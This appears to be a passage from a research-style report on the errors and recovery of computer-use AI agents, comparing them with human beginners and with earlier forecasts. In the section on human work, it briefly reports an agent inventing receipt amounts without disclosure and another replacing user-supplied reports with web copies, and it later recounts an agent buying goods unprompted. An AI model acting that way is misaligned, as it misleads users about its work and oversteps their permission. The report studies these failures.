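| MiniMax M3 | 21.2 steps | 64.3 steps | 80.7 steps | 52.5% |

All six models spent more steps on subgoals they failed than on those they completed. Successive Opus models became much quicker to abandon impossible subgoals, which saves time and avoids aimless clicking. But the newer ones completed a smaller share of the feasible subgoals, perhaps because they gave up on some that needed more effort. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most subgoals and gave up soonest on those it failed, so giving up quickly doesn't have to mean completing far fewer.

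A successful run can still include many wasted steps. Opus 5 completed every subgoal in one task after getting stuck several times, once for 59 steps unrelated to the goal. That run would count as a success on an ordinary benchmark, but a user would pay for the extra steps and might have to undo their effects.

In the phone tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate but the lowest recovery score, which combines how often and how quickly an agent gets back on course. This may be partly because a model that avoids easy mistakes is scored mostly on how it recovers from hard ones. The tests also limited each run to 15 actions, which left little room to repair a mistake.

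### A second model that checks each step

Some agents use a separate model to catch mistakes. Sun and colleagues added one that checks for changes the agent didn't cause. *BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for phone apps that checks the agent's own actions. After each action, a simple rule tests whether the page has changed, and a model judges whether the new page brings the task closer to completion. If either check fails, another model proposes a different action to take from the previous page.

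The system raised task success from 48.46% to 54.11%, but each step took about twice as long. Nearly all of the gain came from the judging model. The rule added less than half a point because a capable agent rarely takes an action that has no effect.

The checker repaired about 12% of errors, far below the nine in ten in the calculation above. Of every 1,000 actions, about 195 were wrong. The checker noticed 85 of these and corrected 24. It also raised 28 false alarms and replaced eight correct actions with wrong ones. In the 300-step example, this repair rate would raise the chance of success only from 5% to about 7%, even without counting the errors the checker introduced.

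The test also made undoing unusually easy. It used a stored map of each app's pages, so the system could go back and try again without reversing anything in a live account. In *BEAP-Agent*'s desktop tests, the agent started backtracking in 35.8% of tasks and reached a valid state in 65.5% of the attempts.

For actions that can't be undone, a checker has to predict the outcome before the agent acts. Wu and colleagues tried a crude version of this, showing the checker the current page with the planned click or text marked on it instead of the page that followed. The gain in task success shrank from 5.65 points to 0.70. Better predictions might help more, but the drop suggests that a checker designed to inspect outcomes offers little protection against sending the wrong email. Asking the user to confirm the message before it is sent is more dependable.

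### Training on failed runs

Agents that learn by imitating successful runs get little practice at recovering from mistakes, because those runs contain almost none. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) proposes automatically turning successful runs into examples of errors and corrections, then giving the model further practice on live software.

Bu and colleagues collected mistakes that agents make on their own. Their method arranges several attempts at a task as a tree. On successful branches, it finds a point where the agent seems likely to make a mistake and tries new actions from there, which exposes new kinds of mistake. On failed branches, it locates the error and tries to complete the task from the resulting state, using advice drawn from neighbouring attempts. A filter then keeps the correct steps for training, including those in which the agent recognises and repairs a mistake.

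To test the value of this material, the team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples from different sources. In the last three rows, a tenth of the examples show corrections. The figures are percentages:

| Training examples | Errors recognised | Finished after an error | OSWorld, average | OSWorld, all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings without corrections | 15.6 | 10.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 |
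| Human recordings, human corrections | 17.2 | 11.5 | 16.1 | 8.4 |
| Human recordings, corrections of agents' errors | 26.6 | 19.5 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| Agents' runs, corrections of agents' errors | 32.1 | 22.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

Corrections by people helped very little, apparently because people make different mistakes from agents. Corrections of agents' own errors were much more useful, and they improved recovery more than they improved ordinary success. Learning to repair mistakes also made the model more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed in all four runs.

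With 800,000 examples, a 32-billion-parameter version reached 47.4% on OSWorld-Verified and completed 33.8% of the tasks in all four runs. The similarly sized OpenCUA-32B scored 34.1% and 15.5%. The two models learned from different tasks and different amounts of data, so the difference is not all due to recovery.

Training on more corrections doesn't always improve performance. In the experiments with 100,000 examples, performance peaked when corrections made up 10% of the training data. At 30%, the OSWorld score fell to 14.8%, lower than with no corrections. Bu and colleagues also found that even their finished model sometimes used up its steps on needless reflection.

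## Whether agents err like human beginners

Bu and colleagues found that examples of people's corrections did little to help a small model repair its own errors, apparently because people and agents go wrong in different ways. This result fits poorly with the popular comparison of agents to human beginners. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, write that agents in unfamiliar software "behave more like novices than professionals". The comparison is reassuring because beginners improve with practice and a manager knows roughly what to check in their work. If it is accurate, agents should find the same tasks hard as beginners do, make the same kinds of error and benefit from the same help.

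### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason sorted human errors by where they arise. According to *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), which applies their scheme to spreadsheets, an error is a mistake if the plan was wrong, even if the person carried it out well. If the plan was right but the execution went wrong, the error is a slip or a lapse. A slip is an error in the action itself, and a lapse is usually a failure of memory, often from having too much to keep in mind. *OntoPret* (2025) describes a fuller version of Reason's scheme, which divides mistakes into two kinds and adds deliberate violations.

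Suppose an office worker has to add up the June expenses and save the workbook. Any of these could go wrong:

- Slip: the worker means to click on C5 and clicks on C6.
- Lapse: the worker enters the total and forgets to save.
- Rule-based mistake: the worker adds up the whole column, which usually works, but this column already contains a subtotal.
- Knowledge-based mistake: the worker doesn't know that a filter is hiding some rows, and leaves them out.
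- Violation: the sheet is locked, and the worker knowingly gets around the lock.

*Thinking is Bad* (2008), another paper on spreadsheet errors, points out that the distinction between rule-based and knowledge-based errors comes from studies of experienced professionals, and that people without much expertise have few rules to apply. Beginners should therefore make many knowledge-based mistakes. *A New Era in Human Factors Engineering* (2024), a survey, says they may also make slips and lapses because they don't know the interface, but it doesn't measure this.

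Studies that compare people with agents report more about how often newcomers succeed than about how they fail. The students in the original OSWorld test didn't know the programs but completed 72% of the tasks. In *OS-Omni*, people with basic software skills who hadn't seen the tasks completed about 77%. Neither group consisted of complete beginners, and other studies used skilled users or hired professionals.

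### Which tasks are hard

*OSWorld 2.0*, from XLANG Lab, compares how hard each task is for people and for agents. A task counts as hard for people if a skilled user would need more than two hours, and easy if they would need less than 30 minutes. It counts as hard for agents if the average partial score of five models was below 30%, and easy if it was above 70%. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents. But only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard.

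The 11.1% and 76.3% figures are both weaker evidence than they seem. The published percentages fit the benchmark's 108 tasks only if 38 tasks were hard for people, 61 were in between and nine were easy, so the 11.1% is one task out of nine. The same arithmetic shows that 68 of the 108 tasks, or 63%, were hard for agents. If human difficulty made no difference, about 63% of the tasks that were hard for people would still have been hard for agents, so 76.3% is only a modest overlap.

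Time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Copying 300 addresses takes hours but isn't hard, and some of the time is spent waiting for the software. The people who tested OS-Omni's tasks took more steps on macOS than on Android (about 89 versus 46) but less time (about 165 seconds versus 207).

Averaging over five models also hides differences between them. If three strong agents score 90%, 90% and 80% on a task and two weak ones score 30% each, the average is 64%, so the task doesn't count as easy. The lab calls its thresholds illustrative. It thinks agents struggle with short tasks that require quick reactions, such as closing a moving pop-up, or a visual check of an edited image or video.

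OS-Omni provides a clearer comparison, with newer models and a human group closer to beginners. It has 48 tasks on each of six platforms, and its designers tried to balance the number of steps a person would need on each. Agents worked from screenshots alone. These are the success rates in percent:

| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 95.8 |
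| Web | 76.9 | 70.8 | 87.5 | 81.3 |
| Android | 72.6 | 81.3 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Windows | 78.4 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| macOS | 79.8 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 39.6 |
| iOS | 75.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 18.8 |

People's success rates differ by about seven points across platforms, while Gemini 4 Argon's differ by 77. The agent outperforms most people on Linux but fails four out of five tasks on an iPhone, which would be very odd for a human beginner. Familiarity may explain part of the gap, since the Linux tasks run on Ubuntu, as does OSWorld, a benchmark developers have worked on since 2024. But each platform also has its own tasks and its own software for relaying the agent's actions, and these differences could also explain some of the gap.

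Agents also succeed much less often when they can't work in their usual way. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks in Windows, then gave the tasks to agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78.3% of them in its normal setup, 41.7% with only a keyboard and 28.3% when it saw the screen through a 150% magnifier. Sighted people who had just lost their mouse would probably struggle too, and they would be a better comparison for beginner-like behaviour than blind people who use a keyboard and screen reader every day and are experts at it.

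Kelly and colleagues found that the types of question that were easier for people tended to be harder for the models behind agents. People working without calculators or other aids were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%), while models averaged 98% on the mathematical questions and 83% on the visual ones. Across 19 narrower types, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest types for people and the hardest for models.

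The team chose questions that a model had gotten wrong, which may exaggerate the reversal, since such mathematical questions may contain tricks that also mislead people. The people also answered a larger set of questions than the 18 models did, although five earlier models that answered the full set showed the same order. These were single questions, so they don't show how the difference affects a long task at a computer.

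### Misread screens and invented receipts

In the office study by Artificial Analysis, misreading the screen caused 48% to 100% of each audited model's losses, while several agents lost no points through the mouse or keyboard. A beginner at spreadsheets would presumably have the opposite trouble, since they can read the 52 in a cell but don't know which menu makes a chart. If an agent reads 52 as 62 and enters the wrong total, its plan was right and it typed what it meant to type. The error is closest to a slip, but it occurs in reading the screen rather than in typing.

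Two tasks account for most of the points the leading models lost, and in both a person could follow the drawn line with a finger. But the firm gives no human scores for these tasks, and a person would also fail if the line were tangled enough.

Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of models' wrong answers to visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture caused 31% of all wrong answers, which fits the trouble with drawn lines, and miscounting caused another 23%. Of 303 counting errors, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element. Models also repeatedly had trouble with objects that partly hid one another, such as keys bunched on a ring. The shares are approximate, because another AI model assigned the causes and a second one agreed with it in 84% of cases.

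The share of failures caused by perception errors depends on the test. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which covers intuitive judgments about pictures, they accounted for 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models. Another 41% came from failing to infer something the picture didn't directly show, and 5% from errors in abstract reasoning.

Other errors look much more human. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues studied, the model gave the textbook answer to a riddle whose wording had changed, or accepted a false premise. People did this too. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people who answered named a real treaty. In 42 cases, small models made something like a slip of the pen, working out the right result step by step and then writing down a different one.

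Agents also have plenty of lapses. In OS-Omni, one agent submitted the same bank transfer twice. Another made five travel bookings but duplicated one and left another out. Bu and colleagues describe an agent that was about to save an exported image without first renaming it as the user had asked. People make similar errors when they are interrupted halfway through a list of chores. Wang and colleagues tested agents on tasks written by ordinary users and found that the agents also forgot things, drifted from their plans and asked too few questions, although the models were from 2024 and 2025.

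The errors most like a beginner's come from not knowing the software. *GUI vs. CLI* lists failing to find the right menu, tab or hidden setting as one of three recurring problems for agents that work through the screen. The other two are failing to complete a series of steps in the right order and stopping without checking that the program has produced the file.

A few errors have no obvious human counterpart. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists agent errors for training a model that checks each action. Some are ordinary slips, such as clicking just outside a button. In another, the agent plans the correct action but leaves out a quotation mark, so the harness can't parse its request and the action fails.

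The closest comparison of people and agents on the same work is *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, which set 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. Three qualified freelancers (48 in all) and four agents from 2025 did each task. At a high level, people's and agents' steps matched 83% of the time and came in almost the same order. But the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, while people moved between spreadsheets, presentation software and other tools. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's.

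One agent had to copy the amounts from pictures of receipts into a spreadsheet. It failed to extract them and entered plausible numbers instead, without disclosing that it had made them up. Another agent had trouble reading the company reports that a user had supplied, so it searched the web for replacements. The people, by contrast, often checked intermediate results and went back to the instructions during long tasks.

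Invented receipts are hard to classify under Reason's scheme. If the agent knew that the numbers were false, the nearest category is a violation, but the record of its reasoning doesn't show whether it knew. The study also can't show that agents differ from beginners, because its human workers were professionals, and a nervous trainee might invent receipts too.

### What helps

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents benefit from a clearer interface. They built pairs of word-processor interfaces with the same 63 functions. One version followed ten established design principles for human users. The other added larger buttons, consistent controls, visible ways to go back and step-by-step instructions. For instance, the agent had to drag a picture to rotate it in the first version but could use buttons in the second.

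With all the changes, the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, rose from 13% to 59%. Agent S3, running on GPT-5.4 Mini, went from 21% to 61%. Better instructions alone raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate from 3% to 38%. The gains would be smaller in everyday use, because the team wrote tasks that depended on the changed parts of the interface.

Large buttons and clear instructions seem suited to beginners, but we can't tell whether beginners would gain as much from them, because the people in the study only compared screenshots of the two versions. They mostly rated the versions equally good, and nobody measured how many tasks they could finish with each. A design that looks no better to experienced users could still help someone who has never used a word processor.

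Two cases in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* suggest that demonstrations help agents in some situations, although each is only a single example. When the researchers gave the agent a record of how a person had handled the receipts, it went through them one at a time and got the amounts right. Its apparent inability to read the receipts was therefore at least partly due to a poor method. In a data-analysis task, a similar record didn't help because the agent couldn't navigate to the files. Once a person had gathered them, it finished the analysis correctly. Many people would have the same problem, since a demonstration teaches a procedure but doesn't supply a missing practical skill.

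Extra thinking helps much less with seeing than with reasoning. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its floor (the share of questions it got right every time) fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. A person who miscounts the mugs in a picture can look again, mug by mug. The models had no tool for enlarging part of the picture, so the test doesn't rule out that a closer look would help them too.

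The training result from Bu and colleagues is the best evidence that agents and people need different help. However, it concerns what to put in a training set, and human beginners don't learn from 100,000 recorded examples.

A direct test would give beginners and agents the same unfamiliar program and divide each group at random. Some would get no help, and others would get a demonstration, written instructions, larger controls or practice with feedback. Reviewers would then sort the errors into slips, lapses and mistakes without knowing whether a person or an agent had made them. If a demonstration raised beginners' scores from 40% to 70% but agents' only to 45%, and larger controls raised agents' to 70% but beginners' only to 45%, the two groups would need different help despite starting with the same score.

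The test would also have to define practice for an agent, which, unlike a person, usually starts each task with no memory of the last one. An agent using the same model can improve only if the harness keeps notes or the developer trains the model further. The researchers would then need to test both groups on a redesigned version of the program to find out whether either had learned more than a fixed sequence of clicks. None of these studies followed beginners and agents through training in this way.

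### Foreseeing failures

The evidence suggests that agents err only partly like human beginners. Like beginners, they have trouble finding controls and remembering to save. But they also have expert-level speed and calculation, and they make reading errors that few sighted office workers would make so often. There is more hope for the beginner-like errors, which practice or better instructions should reduce. Training on more screenshots may also improve reading, but more experience with spreadsheets alone may not.

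Errors that a human beginner would be unlikely to make are harder to foresee, because people judge a task by how hard they would find it. A manager reviewing a trainee's spreadsheet can reasonably expect the copied numbers to be right and check the difficult formulas instead. An agent may get the formulas right but copy a number incorrectly. Small errors are especially easy to miss, since a total that is off by one looks plausible.

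Such errors aren't necessarily random, though. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, when five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Companies that test agents on their own documents can therefore learn which charts or scans cause trouble, even if they would never have guessed the pattern. But it is hard to know how far to generalise, because the gaps Kelly and colleagues found were so narrow.

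Neither kind of error by itself shows a lack of understanding. An accountant who needs new glasses may misread a receipt and still know how to treat the expense. Humanlike errors don't prove understanding either. A model trained on human writing could give the usual answer to an altered riddle simply because that answer is common.

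## Which failures disappeared and which remained

If practice and better models remove agents' errors, the failures that people complained about in 2024 and 2025 should be rarer by now. Developers and reviewers described many of these failures when the first agents came out, so this can be checked.

### The early complaints

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) said that Claude had difficulty with scrolling, dragging and zooming, which people do effortlessly. A companion post, *Developing a computer use model*, added that Claude saw the screen as a "flipbook" of still images and could miss brief notifications. While Anthropic's staff were recording launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another session, it stopped working on a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National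 Park.

Xie and colleagues sampled 550 failed runs from their 2024 tests and found inaccurate clicks in more than three quarters of them. The agents had often written a correct plan before clicking in the wrong place. They also lacked basic knowledge of the programs. When asked to reduce an image's brightness in GIMP, one agent couldn't find the right menu and tried one after another until it ran out of steps.

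OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) listed slideshows and calendars as weak points of its browser agent. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reported the agent's successes in ten attempts at each of several requests. It made a shopping list in a to-do app all ten times, but found a suitable house on a property site only three times. It formatted text in an unfamiliar web editor four times. It found a concert hall eight times when the request explained which filters to use, and three times without that explanation.

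Reviewers found other problems:

- Qin (2025), in *Failure Modes of OpenAI Operator*, gave the agent five tasks and it failed all of them. Qin, whose team at MIT was collecting training data for such agents, thought it aimed its clicks very well but didn't understand how web tools worked.
- Lee (2025), in *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, asked Operator to buy the ticked items on a 16-item shopping list. It misread "(5)" as 15, included items without ticks and left three things out of the cart. On a second attempt the site logged it out, and it then wrongly insisted that some items weren't available for delivery.
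- A reviewer in the NZ Herald asked Operator to find the cheapest eggs and then got an alert from a credit card app, because the agent had bought some.
- A Bloomberg reviewer, according to Futurism's *Then what's the point?*, found that it often got the details wrong in a spreadsheet for a schedule.

The table compares these complaints with the latest evidence on each:

| Failure | Who named it | Later evidence | State in late 2026 |
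|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | Anthropic, 2024 | Five models lost no points to browser actions in the office study by Artificial Analysis | Gone in office software |
| Dragging | Anthropic, 2024 | 74.3% of drags and pointer movements by Claude Opus 4.8 made progress, but only 44.9% of those by Claude Sonnet 5 | Reduced in some models |
| Zooming | Anthropic, 2024 | Some harnesses now let the model enlarge part of a screenshot, which isn't the same as zooming within a program | Unclear |
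| Missing brief events | Anthropic, 2024 | Moving pop-ups still misled agents in mid-2026 | Present |
| Inaccurate clicks | Xie and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro | Gone in office software, reduced elsewhere |
| Not knowing the program | Xie and colleagues, 2024; Qin, 2025 | A lack of domain knowledge was the main reason given for failures on Agents' Last Exam | Present in specialist software |
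| Pop-ups and moved windows | Xie and colleagues, 2024 | Agents running on GPT-5.5 still lost success to such disturbances | Reduced, but present in models up to mid-2026 |
| Slideshows, spreadsheets and text editing | OpenAI and Bloomberg's reviewer, 2025 | Top models score 98% in PowerPoint, Excel and Word | Gone on short, clear tasks |
| Calendars | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI says Astra can organise a calendar | Probably reduced |
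| Unfamiliar interfaces | OpenAI, 2025 | Gemini 4 Argon completed 95.8% of OS-Omni's Linux tasks but 18.8% of its iPhone tasks | Present |
| Misreading lists and numbers | Lee, 2025 | Misreading is now the main cause of lost points in office work | Reduced |
| Buying without permission | NZ Herald, 2025 | Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of OpenAI's internal safety tests, against 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Reduced |

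OpenAI chose the tasks in the last row because they tended to provoke misbehaviour. If it found them by watching earlier models misbehave, a newer model would look better partly because of how the tasks were chosen.

### What replaced the bad clicks

Clicking has improved the most. The best evidence for this is a study by Artificial Analysis, which gave the models it tested tools for clicking, double-clicking, right-clicking, scrolling and typing, but not for dragging. The study therefore can't show whether agents have learned to drag.

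As agents got better at clicking, other errors became more visible. In 2024 an agent couldn't find GIMP's brightness control. In January 2025 Operator entered the wrong number when Qin asked it to lower an image's brightness by 20% and raise its contrast by 15%. By December 2026 the leading models rarely entered a wrong value in office software unless they had misread something first.

A cause can account for a larger share of failures even as the failures it causes become rarer. Misreading now causes most of the lost points in office work, but the top models lose only about two points in a hundred. Lee's shopping list shows that agents were already misreading in 2025, when other errors were common enough to hide it.

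The early lists are also a biased sample of failures, because developers read them and work on the listed problems. OpenAI said in January 2025 that Operator had trouble with slideshows, and in September 2026 it advertised Astra's slides. Such a repair shows that developers can fix a known failure, but not that agents cope better with problems nobody has listed.

Xie and colleagues noticed that agents' success varied much more than people's from one group of programs to another, a weakness that is harder to fix this way. People completed between 70.5% and 75% of the tasks in every group, while GPT-4o, given screenshots and the accessibility tree, completed 41.67% of the operating-system tasks and 6.16% of the office ones. Office software is now among the easiest for agents. But OS-Omni's results show that agents remain far more uneven than people, although differences in its tasks and software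 may explain part of that gap.

### Forecasts and outcomes

*AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. The highest score at the time of publication was Operator's 38%. The best verified score that August was 60.8%. Agent S3 reached 69.9% in early October, though only by choosing the best of ten attempts, and single attempts passed 65% by the end of the year.

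*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called *AI 2027*'s OSWorld forecast accurate but about a month late. Critics replied that a month is a large error in a forecast made four months ahead, and that the forecast referred to the original OSWorld, while the later scores came from the repaired version. The second objection is fair but doesn't clearly favour either side, because the repair raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 28% to about 36% but lowered Operator's.

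*Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) makes a better criticism by noting that the chapter on mid-2025 contained only two numerical predictions and many of the others were vague or had already come true.

*AI 2027* also predicted that publicly available models would reach 80% by April 2026. H Company's Holo3, a specialised model, scored 80.4% in a verified test that month. Anthropic originally reported 78.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, a general model, then restated the score as 82.8%. Whether a general model also reached 80% depends on which score one uses, but the forecast was good either way.

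Other forecasters were too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, made when the best OSWorld score was 24.5%. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%, but the actual score was 72.6%, again from the best of ten attempts. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was not sceptical about AI.

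*AI 2027* also predicted that the agents of 2025 would be impressive in theory but "in practice unreliable", and that they would struggle to find many users. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged both of its predictions broadly right. It put overall progress on its numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, so OSWorld scores kept closer to the scenario than most other measures did.

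### Patel's bet on reliable agents

In 2025, two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, expected computer-use agents to be reliable by the end of 2026. In their example, a user could tell an agent to do their taxes, and the agent would search the user's email and shopping orders, chase missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and submit the return.

In a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel bet against this for three reasons:

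1. Feedback is slow. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the task correctly, and processing images makes each attempt expensive.
2. Training data is scarce. The internet holds vast amounts of text, but no comparable record of people using computers.
3. Simple ideas take years to get right. Reasoning models arrived about two years after GPT-4, though the training method looks simple in hindsight.

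Patel estimated a 50% chance that by 2028 an agent could do a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week.

With a few weeks of 2026 left, Patel appears to have won the bet. OpenAI has shown Astra preparing a tax return, but only in a demonstration, and in the available results agents still fail to finish more than half of OSWorld 2.0's long workflows. Patel's argument about data now looks weaker. Patel doubted that having models build their own practice software would work soon, but about a year later the CUA-Gym team had AI agents build such software, and training on it raised scores. The argument about slow feedback still fits the results, since agents have improved much more on short tasks than on long ones.

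Patel has since become more optimistic about AI in general. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics. But that progress doesn't by itself remove the feedback problem, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, while a misclassified business expense may go unnoticed for months.

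### Vanishing or moving to harder tasks

The tasks that agents fail are now much longer. In 2024 GPT-4V completed 4.59% of the OSWorld tasks that took people more than three minutes and 16.78% of those that took less than one. In 2026 GPT-5.5 completed 16.7% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a skilled person between 90 and 137 minutes, which is close to the second rate on tasks about a hundred times as long. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.5 had up to 500 steps instead of 15, and because annotators estimated the OSWorld 2.0 task times instead of measuring them.

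This could mean that the old failures are gone and long tasks produce new ones, or that the old failures remain but now take longer tasks to show up. An agent that mishandles one pop-up in 50 will look almost perfect on a test with one pop-up per task, but it has about a one-in-three chance of mishandling at least one in a task with 20.

Rerunning old disturbance tests on new models would help tell these apart. Xie and colleagues ran a suitable test on 28 tasks that their agent did fairly well, succeeding 50.79% of the time. They moved the program's window, shrank it to its smallest size, or covered the screen with unrelated programs. Success fell by 60% to 80%. The agent could sometimes switch to the right window but didn't maximise it. Some of the fall may have come from picking tasks on which the agent had been lucky the first time.

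In the later tests by Sun and colleagues, minimising a window lowered the success rate of the specialised model UI-TARS-72B by only about a third, so training on interfaces seems to have reduced this weakness before the newest models appeared.

A rerun on current models should include new disturbances and longer tasks as well as the original ones. The explanations predict different losses:

| Explanation | Old disturbance, short task | New disturbance, short task | Old disturbance, long task |
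|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness has vanished | Small | Small | Small |
| It now shows mainly on long tasks | Small | Small | Large |
| Developers fixed only the familiar cases | Small | Large | Small |

The old test alone can't separate them, because all three predict a small loss there. It would also need more than 28 tasks, since a ten-point loss on 28 is fewer than three tasks. The long tasks would need an undisturbed version for comparison, since agents often fail them even without a disturbance.

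### Competence and performance

Even a large loss wouldn't settle whether an agent's competence is shallow. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence (what someone knows) from performance (what they do on a particular occasion). A person who knows how to spell "necessary" may still mistype it on a small phone. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines, arguing that a machine's failure may reflect the limits it works under and that a fair comparison gives both sides similar limits.

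An agent can fail even when it has a correct plan. The harness may shrink a checkbox to five pixels, too small for the model to make out, or a button may move while the model is choosing its next action. The harness may also end the run after 15 steps or send clicks to the wrong coordinates. The runs with a correct plan and a bad click that Xie and colleagues found in 2024 fit this description well.

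Slow reactions and poor motor control limit agents' performance, but a model that fails to close a moving pop-up for these reasons may still understand pop-ups. Steelman Labs draws a more skeptical conclusion from the same limits.

A skeptic can fairly object that such excuses are too easy to find. If an optimist blames one failure on the agent's vision, the next on timing and a third on the harness, no result could count against the claim that agents are competent.

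Anyone who blames a failure on a particular limit should predict that the agent will succeed once that limit is removed, and should accept the result if it doesn't. o3's score on OSWorld-Verified more than doubled in a harness with a separate model to find its targets, so poor aim probably explains many of its earlier failures. For the moving pop-up advertisement, testers could freeze the screen while the model thinks. They could also put people under the agent's limits by showing them one still image every six seconds and delaying their clicks by six seconds. If people then chase the advertisement around the page too, those timing limits explain the agent's failure.

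In *StressWeb*, a rule requiring double-clicks barely slowed people down but cut the agents' scores by about half, even though the page put them under no time pressure. Scores recovered only slightly when a written notice stated the rule, so missing information can't explain most of the drop. Unless the harness made double-clicking difficult, this is evidence of a real gap in competence, at least in models from 2025.

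Skeptics who attribute every success to an agent's familiarity with the program also need to say in advance which programs are unfamiliar. If they call a program familiar whenever an agent succeeds in it, no result could disprove their claim.

An agent can misread an invoice total because it doesn't perceive the image clearly or because it misinterprets what the image shows. The result is the same for someone who only wants the invoice paid, but the distinction matters more to a developer, who could fix the first problem with a sharper image but not the second.

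### Limits of present methods

Several of the most prominent failures of 2024 faded within two years, while agents kept the same basic loop of screenshots and actions. That counts against the common argument that a current weakness, such as clicking badly, is a sign of a permanent limit, and that present methods therefore can't produce capable general agents. Lee found Operator nowhere near ready for real use but still expected developers to fix its flaws. Lee doubted whether people would want such agents at all, since ordering the groceries took less than four minutes without one.

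But past fixes don't guarantee future ones, and some remaining failures may need a different design. The clearest example is the flipbook problem, which comes from using still images and has persisted through several generations of models. Adding video or a fast mouse controller might solve it while still using a language model for planning. That would show that the screenshot loop was too limited, but not that language models are a dead end.

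Patel's post describes a deeper problem: models don't learn on the job as people do. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes about what went wrong. An agent that discovers a program needs double-clicks will usually have to discover it again the next day, whereas an office worker would remember. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

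Most benchmarks can't measure whether agents have become better at learning from their mistakes, because they reset the computer and the agent before every task. A better test would give an agent the same unfamiliar program every day for a month and count how often it repeated a mistake.
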